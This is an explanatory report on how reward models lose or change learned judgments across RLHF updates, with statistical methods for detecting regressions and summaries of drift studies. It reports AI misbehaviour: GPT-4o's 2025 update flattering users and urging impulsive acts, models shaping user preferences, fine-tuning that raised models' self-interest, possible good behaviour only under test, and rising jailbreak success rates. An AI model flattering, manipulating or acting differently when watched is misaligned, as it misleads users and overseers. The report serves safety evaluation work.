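When new labels disagree with old ones, the disagreement may be noise. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On the six cases that were repeated, participants departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the case was difficult. If those departures were independent, two answers from the same person to the same case would differ 11% to 32% of the time. So a team that relabels old pairs and finds 15% disagreement has little evidence that anyone's values have changed.

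Some participants did change systematically, relying on fewer features of the patients in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants may have worked out what they cared about, which would make their later answers better, or may have been tired, which would make their earlier answers better. Giving recent labels more weight makes sense if people changed their minds, while training that is robust to noise makes sense if they were tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, and they recommend asking people for their reasons.

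A new population of annotators can produce the same pattern. Son and colleagues simulated gradual drift by moving from the survey answers of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil, so the preferences shifted without anyone changing their mind. A company that moves its annotation work to another country would see a similar shift in its labels, and giving older labels less weight would replace one population's preferences with another's.

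The policy may also have changed what people prefer. If a chat model flatters its users for months, they may come to expect flattery and rate it highly, and the next update would discard their earlier preference for candour. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of the right objective when an AI system can influence preferences, such as judging its actions by people's initial or current preferences. Each definition either permits undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be practical. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) reports sustained drops in diversity after releases of new GPT versions, consistent with models and users reinforcing each other's beliefs.

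*PEARL* responds to all these causes in the same way. Its running average gives the latest error a weight of 70%, so one careless rating can trigger more exploration just as a real change would. This does little harm when the system is choosing between harmless responses, but it would be more serious if the same signal made the system forget a judgment about poisons.

### Fixing some judgments by decision

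*Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, describes alignment over time as a problem of deciding which values to preserve, update or apply only in certain contexts. One answer is for the developer to make some of these decisions instead of leaving them to the algorithm. The developer could keep a small set of comparisons on chosen topics and replay them at full weight in every round, whatever their age. New labels that contradict them would go to a reviewer instead of into the training data.

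The argument for keeping some refusals fixed is that a refusal the model keeps too long is a nuisance until somebody corrects it, but one it wrongly drops could help someone make a poison. Fixed judgments are also easier to check. In *Claude's new constitution*, a post about the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic explains that firm rules can make a model more predictable, transparent and testable. It reserves these rules, which it calls hard constraints, for a few high-stakes behaviours.

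The objection to preserving earlier preferences is that it also preserves mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges that rules can work badly in unforeseen situations. *ProgressGym* (2024) argues that human feedback contains the moral blind spots of its time, and that AI systems trained on it could entrench them. It gives the abolition of slavery as an example of the kind of progress this could hinder.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled the cost of such entrenchment. In their model, the best values for a society drift at a steady speed $v$. People adapt to them at rate $w$, while a personal assistant pulls them back with strength $\alpha$ towards its record of their past values, which it updates at rate $\lambda$. In the long run, people's values trail the best ones by

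$$\frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\lambda w}\,v.$$

Without an assistant, $w = 0.05$ gives a lag equal to 20 time steps of drift. With an assistant, the lag rises to 40 when $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are both 0.1, and to 220 if the assistant updates ten times more slowly. But the model assumes that drift always leads towards better values, so it can't be used to compare the harm of freezing a mistake with the benefit of resisting manipulation or noise.

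A developer can fix a judgment so that new labels alone cannot change it, but still revise it after a review and with a written reason. Anthropic treats its whole constitution as open to revision. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the company expects parts of its thinking to look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong in retrospect" and intends to revise it. Mowshowitz wants a firmer procedure. Before changing the constitution, Anthropic would always consult Amanda Askell, who works on it, and the latest Claude Opus model, and it would announce publicly if it overrode either of them.

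## Detecting a lost judgment between rounds

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short first account, attributes this behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the reward changed.

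OpenAI trains its policies on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It also made other changes, including new uses of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

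The judgment was lost because a new signal diluted it, not because the parameters drifted. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. The primary reward model scores a candid reply 2 points above a flattering one, and the new signal scores the flattering reply 3 points higher. If the two signals have equal weight, the candid reply's combined margin is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, so the policy learns to flatter. The primary reward model still orders the pair correctly, so its retention matrix would show no loss. A developer who trains on a weighted sum therefore has to test the sum as well as each signal separately.

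The update passed OpenAI's offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But that test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback as the new signal, so it was unlikely to expose the fault. None of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because the user results were positive.

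OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, consider an early trial phase for volunteers, and block launches over behaviour problems even when user tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### A fixed set of comparisons for each judgment

A team can test for such a loss before it trains a policy:

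1. List the judgments that the update should preserve, and separately those that it should change.
2. For each judgment, collect pairs of responses with labels from several annotators, and never train on them.
3. Set a limit on how many of these pairs may become wrong.
4. Score every pair with the old and new reward models, and with the full weighted reward if there are several signals.
5. Count the pairs that have become wrong and those that have become right, and read the ones that have become wrong.

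For GPT-4o, one such set could have paired candid replies with flattering ones. Scoring 300 pairs takes only 600 evaluations per reward model and requires no new responses, so developers can run the test on every candidate update.

Setting the limit in advance matters because a team with good average results has a strong incentive to explain away a bad result. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that included such a limit in the training problem, where the developer improves the new model subject to a cap, possibly zero, on newly wrong answers. In practice, that work replaced the strict cap with a training term that keeps the new model close to the old one, so a developer would still have to check the new model on held-out pairs.

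### Negative flips

A negative flip is an example that the old model gets right and the new model gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues studied negative flips in image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) and defined the negative flip rate as their share of all test examples. A positive flip is an old error that the new model corrects. The table gives an invented result for a reward model tested on 1,000 pairs.

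| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 700 | 60 |
| Old model wrong | 40 | 200 |

Accuracy falls from 76% to 74%, and the negative flip rate is 6% (60 of 1,000 examples). Published rates use different denominators, so they are not always comparable. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the number of examples the old model got right, which gives 60/760 = 7.9% here. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also reports the share of the new model's errors that are negative flips, which is 60/260 = 23% here.

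Negative flips occur even when accuracy hardly changes. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of the images, which implies a negative flip rate of about 5.2%. Sheng and Lu found many more flips between successive releases of open language models. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy on 3,000 difficult multiple-choice questions fell by only 0.6 points, but the new model missed 277 of the 951 questions the old one had answered correctly. On a mathematics benchmark, an update to Mistral raised accuracy by 1.8 points, but the new version missed 248 of the 449 questions the old one had answered correctly.

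Full retraining does not prevent a model from losing earlier judgments. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports a high negative flip rate when developers fine-tune the original pretrained model afresh on old and new data together. Anthropic and Meta updated their reward models in much the same way, so the stable averages in *CharacterFlywheel* do not rule out many reversals of individual pairs.

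To reduce flips, Yan and colleagues trained the new model to match the old model's outputs, with extra weight on examples the old model had classified correctly. This lowered the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the overall error rate stayed near 30%. Giving those examples more weight in ordinary training worked much less well, and on a second dataset it raised the negative flip rate from 7.8% to 11.1%. The equivalent for a reward model would be to preserve the old margins mainly on pairs the old model ordered correctly, which would leave the new model freer to correct the old one's mistakes.

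When a team has no labelled pairs, the new model's low confidence can help it decide which examples to inspect first for flips, but this is a poor substitute for a labelled test set. Sheng and Lu tested confidence as a signal on the multiple-choice questions. Among questions that the old model had answered correctly, the new model was less confident on a lost answer than on a retained one in 82% to 85% of random pairings. Without labels to select those questions, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Other signals did better on programming tasks, but none was best across tasks and updates.

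### Is the loss larger than chance?

In the invented example, 60 pairs became wrong and 40 became right. If the old and new models were equally good, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only these flips. With $b$ for the newly wrong pairs and $c$ for the newly right ones,

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{60-40}{\sqrt{100}} = 2.0.$$

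An exact calculation gives a 2.8% chance of at least 60 negative flips out of 100 if the models are equally good.

Treating the two accuracies as independent gives a different answer. The standard error of the difference would then be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.76\times0.24}{1000}+\frac{0.74\times0.26}{1000}} = 0.0194,$$

so a drop of 0.02 gives $z = 1.03$ and a probability of about 15%. Most teams would dismiss that as noise. The calculation is wrong because both models judged the same pairs. A pair that is difficult for both lowers both accuracies and leaves the difference unchanged.

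*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) used the paired test to check whether more efficient ways of running a language model had damaged it. One version of Llama 3.1 stored some intermediate values with less precision, and its accuracy on about 25,000 questions fell by 0.79 points. Under the paired test, the probability of such a drop occurring by chance was about 1 in 60,000. Another low-precision version changed the outcome on 8.7% of questions, compared with 9.0% for the first, but lost no accuracy, so the total number of flips does not measure damage.

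A team can also use Kübler and colleagues' formula for the test's power to work out how many pairs it needs. If 10% of pairs flip and true accuracy falls by 2 points, a test on 1,000 pairs with a 5% false alarm rate detects the fall only 64% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 1,550 pairs. A non-significant result on a small set is therefore weak evidence that the model kept the judgment.

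They recommend dropping examples that are unlikely to flip, since these add computation without affecting the test. To find them, they ran the old model ten times with some randomness and looked for questions it always got right or always got wrong. That makes sense for small numerical changes but would be risky for reward model updates. If the old model scores a refusal far above a set of poison instructions, a little noise wouldn't reverse that ranking, but later training could.

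Some flips have nothing to do with training. Kübler and colleagues found that 1.3% to 2.8% of outcomes changed when they reran a model with the same weights, sometimes on different hardware or software. If a reward model outputs only a score, such numerical differences should flip only pairs with margins close to zero, but it is safest to score both versions on the same system.

Even a significant result shows only that one trained model is worse than another. To test whether the new comparisons caused the decline, a team could retrain the old reward model on the old data with a different random seed. If that alone produces an equally large decline, the new data probably didn't cause it.

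### A collapse inside a stable average

The paired test can miss a serious loss if it pools different judgments. If an update produces equal numbers of negative and positive flips, the pooled test shows no net change, even when most of the negative flips fall on one judgment.

| Pairs about | Number of pairs | Newly wrong | Newly right | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 25 | 12 | 0 | 3.5 |
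| Everything else | 975 | 48 | 60 | −1.2 |
| All topics | 1,000 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Overall accuracy does not change. If the old model ordered 24 of the 25 dangerous-request pairs correctly, the new one orders 12 correctly, and accuracy on these pairs falls from 96% to 48%. If the two models were equally good, 12 flips would all go from correct to incorrect only once in 4,096 cases.

Testing many judgments separately will produce some false alarms. To account for this, Kübler and colleagues use a test that compares the largest $z$ of any category with simulations in which every flip is equally likely to go either way. For one compressed version of Llama 3.1, the pooled test gave a probability of 21%, while the largest-drop test gave 1.4%. Pooling was more sensitive when all categories got slightly worse, so the researchers recommend running both tests, along with a method that combines the separate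 probabilities.

The test sets also have to be large enough to detect a loss. If a team tests ten judgments and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm, it can divide that 5% equally, allowing each test a 0.5% chance. If a set has no positive flips, it then takes at least eight negative flips to trigger an alarm. In a set of 25 pairs, seven pairs (28%) could flip without triggering one, whereas in a set of 300, eight flips are less than 3%. If none of the 300 pairs flips, the true flip rate on similar pairs is probably below 1%, at 95% confidence.

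These calculations assume that the pairs are independent. Ten rewordings of the wifi question mostly test the same judgment, so the team should count them as one group. For the most dangerous requests, the team could also require a review of every negative flip, whether or not the total is significant. Statistics help to decide whether a loss extends beyond the test set, but the developer doesn't want the updated model to favour even one set of poison instructions.

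### Comparing rewards on different scales

Flip counts ignore the size of margins, but a team cannot compare raw margins directly if two reward models use different scales. Equivalent-policy invariant comparison (EPIC), a distance between reward functions that Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes differences in scale and offset. For a reward model that scores single responses, the calculation reduces to four steps:

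1. Score the same responses to each prompt with both models.
2. Subtract each model's average score for that prompt.
3. Calculate the correlation $\rho$ between the two sets of adjusted scores.
4. Convert it into a distance, $D = \sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$.

The distance is 0 if the adjusted scores differ only by a positive factor, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if one set is the exact reverse of the other. With two responses per prompt, the correlation depends only on the margins:

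$$\rho = \frac{\sum m_{\text{old}}\,m_{\text{new}}}{\sqrt{\sum m_{\text{old}}^2\,\sum m_{\text{new}}^2}}.$$

If four pairs have old margins of 2, 1, 3 and 2, a new model that doubles them all has a distance of 0. If it doubles the last three but moves the first, the wifi pair, to −1, then $\rho = 26/\sqrt{18 \times 57} = 0.81$ and the distance is 0.31. Unlike the spread of scores, the distance responds to a reversed ranking.

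Like average accuracy, this distance can hide a loss that affects few pairs. If 99 pairs go from a margin of 2 to 4 and one goes from 2 to −1, the distance is only 0.06. A team should therefore calculate it separately for each judgment. The distance also depends on which responses are in the test set, since two reward models can agree on all of those responses but disagree about the ones the next policy writes.

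Ignoring scale can be a mistake. Doubling all scores has the same effect on a policy's objective as halving the penalty for straying from the reference model. Scale matters even more when the developer adds several signals together. Suppose the primary reward model, weighted 0.7, scores the candid reply 2 points higher, and the thumbs signal, weighted 0.3, scores the flattering reply 3 points higher. The candid reply wins by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5. If an update halves all the primary model's margins, the flattering reply wins by 0.2. The primary model has no flips and an EPIC distance of 0 from its predecessor, so only a test of the combined reward would reveal the loss.

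### How a fixed test set ages and leaks

The pairs in a fixed set must stay the same for results to be comparable between rounds, but the policy's responses change. After several updates, the policy may flatter in subtler ways, while the set may still consist of crude flattery that any reward model recognises. In *CharacterFlywheel*, reward models that did well on past conversations performed close to chance on conversations from the following month.

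One solution is to keep the original pairs and add a new group of pairs each round, using responses from the latest policy. The team can also score the new group with its stored old reward models, so that every pair has scores from the earliest model onward. It should report results for each group separately, because pooling them would make a change in the test look like a change in the model. If the guidelines change, the team should relabel the affected pairs and record the date and reason.

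Test pairs can also leak into training. Annotators may draw prompts from the same pool as the test set, a replay buffer may include old evaluation data, or synthetic comparisons may contain another model's close paraphrases of test pairs. The reward model can then learn the test pairs while losing the broader judgment. Searching each training batch for exact and near copies reduces the risk, though it will miss some paraphrases.

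A team can overfit to a test set without training on it. If it trains 20 equally good candidate reward models and keeps the one with the best result, the winner will score about 1.9 standard errors above the average candidate by chance alone. A second test set used only for the final decision avoids most of this bias, but it also becomes less reliable if the team keeps reusing it after failed attempts.

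### Measuring drift in the finished model

Outside evaluators usually have no access to a company's reward models, so they can test only the policy. Two studies from 2026 show how much such tests can detect and how easily they can miss a change.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tests whether a model's general tendencies shift after further training. The main test of self-interest has 30 questions, each worded six ways, about whether the model would take more resources or influence than its task requires. A similar set covers whether the model accepts human oversight, and 35 harmful requests test whether it refuses. Another language model classifies the answers.

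Each model answered every question twice, so the two sets of answers should differ only by chance. On self-interest, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, which matches the expected 5%. Most of the noise came from randomness in the tested models' answers, so asking more questions would improve precision more than using a better classifier. The smallest reliably detectable shift in self-interest was about 3 points for a model that reasoned before answering, and 6.5 to 11 points without reasoning.

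Kaplan then created drift deliberately by fine-tuning two small models on 6,000 medical answers, some subtly harmful. The comparison model received only correct answers, to separate the effect of harmful content from that of fine-tuning in general. This comparison was needed because training on correct answers alone lowered Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 points. The table shows the change, in points, in how often the models declined the self-interested option.

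| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

At a harmful share of 75%, Qwen seemed unchanged when it reasoned first, but the same weights showed a 30-point shift with reasoning off. In a separate run, about 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off before the end, reduced the shift from 21 points to 5. A company that tests only the default setting could therefore approve a model that behaves badly in a cheaper setting without reasoning. Some reward models also write out their reasoning before scoring, and a team could test those with and without it.

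The preliminary run is a real example of one score falling while the average stays stable. The overall score across seven tendencies fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the self-interest score fell by about 18. The self-interest estimate was rough because the run had only 47 distinct questions across all seven tendencies. Kaplan wrote new questions for the main study, where the self-interest score fell by 12 points in the same comparison.

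The instrument covers few tendencies. Its questions also look like test questions, so a model that recognises tests might behave better on them than in normal use. Kaplan found no link between how test-like a question looked and how far the answers shifted, but did not study models that hide drift deliberately.

#### The same attacks on two generations

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) compared commercial models with their successors. Professional red-teamers wrote 726 prompts meant to draw out harmful responses, half of them text-only and half with an image. Human raters gave 82,256 harm ratings on a five-point scale, without knowing which model had produced each response. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

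| Models | All prompts | With an image | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 9% → 27% | 30% → 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 5% → 19% | 12% → 20% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 61% → 50% | 63% → 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 47% → 35% | 31% → 33% |

The newer GPT and Claude models were more vulnerable overall, and the newer Pixtral and Qwen models were less vulnerable. GPT improved slightly on text-only prompts, but its vulnerability rate on prompts with images tripled, so a text-only test would have shown only the improvement.

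The comparison between generations is less reliable than it seems from the number of ratings. Seventeen people rated the older models and a second group of 12 rated the newer ones, but Ford and colleagues did not have the second group rate the older responses too. A stricter second group could have made the newer models look more harmful. That would probably have affected all four families, though, so strictness alone is unlikely to explain why two got worse and two got better. Having the second group rate a few hundred of the older responses would have measured the difference in strictness.

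The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright less often. Their developers may have wanted fewer refusals and accepted some additional risk, or the increase in harm may have been unintended. Outsiders cannot tell which happened without a record of what each update was meant to change.

#### Tracing a change back to the reward model

Neither study identifies a fault in a reward model. Kaplan's models drifted through ordinary fine-tuning without a reward model, and the commercial models differ from their predecessors in many ways. But a company can use a behavioural change in its own tests to choose which reward model judgments to examine.

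Suppose the old policy declined a dangerous request and the new one answers it. The developer can score both responses with both the old and the new reward model.

| Old reward model scores higher | New reward model scores higher | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal | The refusal | The policy forgot, or another reward signal outweighed this one |
| The refusal | The harmful answer | The update reversed the judgment, by accident or on purpose |
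| The harmful answer | The harmful answer | The error was there before the update |
| The harmful answer | The refusal | The update fixed the reward model, but the policy has not caught up |

OpenAI's account of GPT-4o fits the first row, with flattery in place of the harmful answer. As in Meta's comparison of two reward models, a disagreement is a reason to look more closely, but it does not by itself show which model is right. The developer should repeat the check on many pairs, because a single reversal could be one of the ordinary differences between two trained models.

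A policy can still behave well after its reward model has lost an earlier preference, so good behavior is weaker evidence than a direct test of the reward model. Reinforcement learning may not have run long enough for the policy to learn the reversed preference, or the training prompts may not have included the relevant requests. The fault could then surface several rounds later, when the developer trains longer or changes the prompts. A direct test would reveal it before the policy learned from it.

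There is little public evidence on how the two kinds of test relate over many rounds. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RLHF* (2026) calls the existing evidence "genuinely thin" and proposes a multi-round experiment on an open model that would track separate abilities, including rare ones, after each update. It reports no results.
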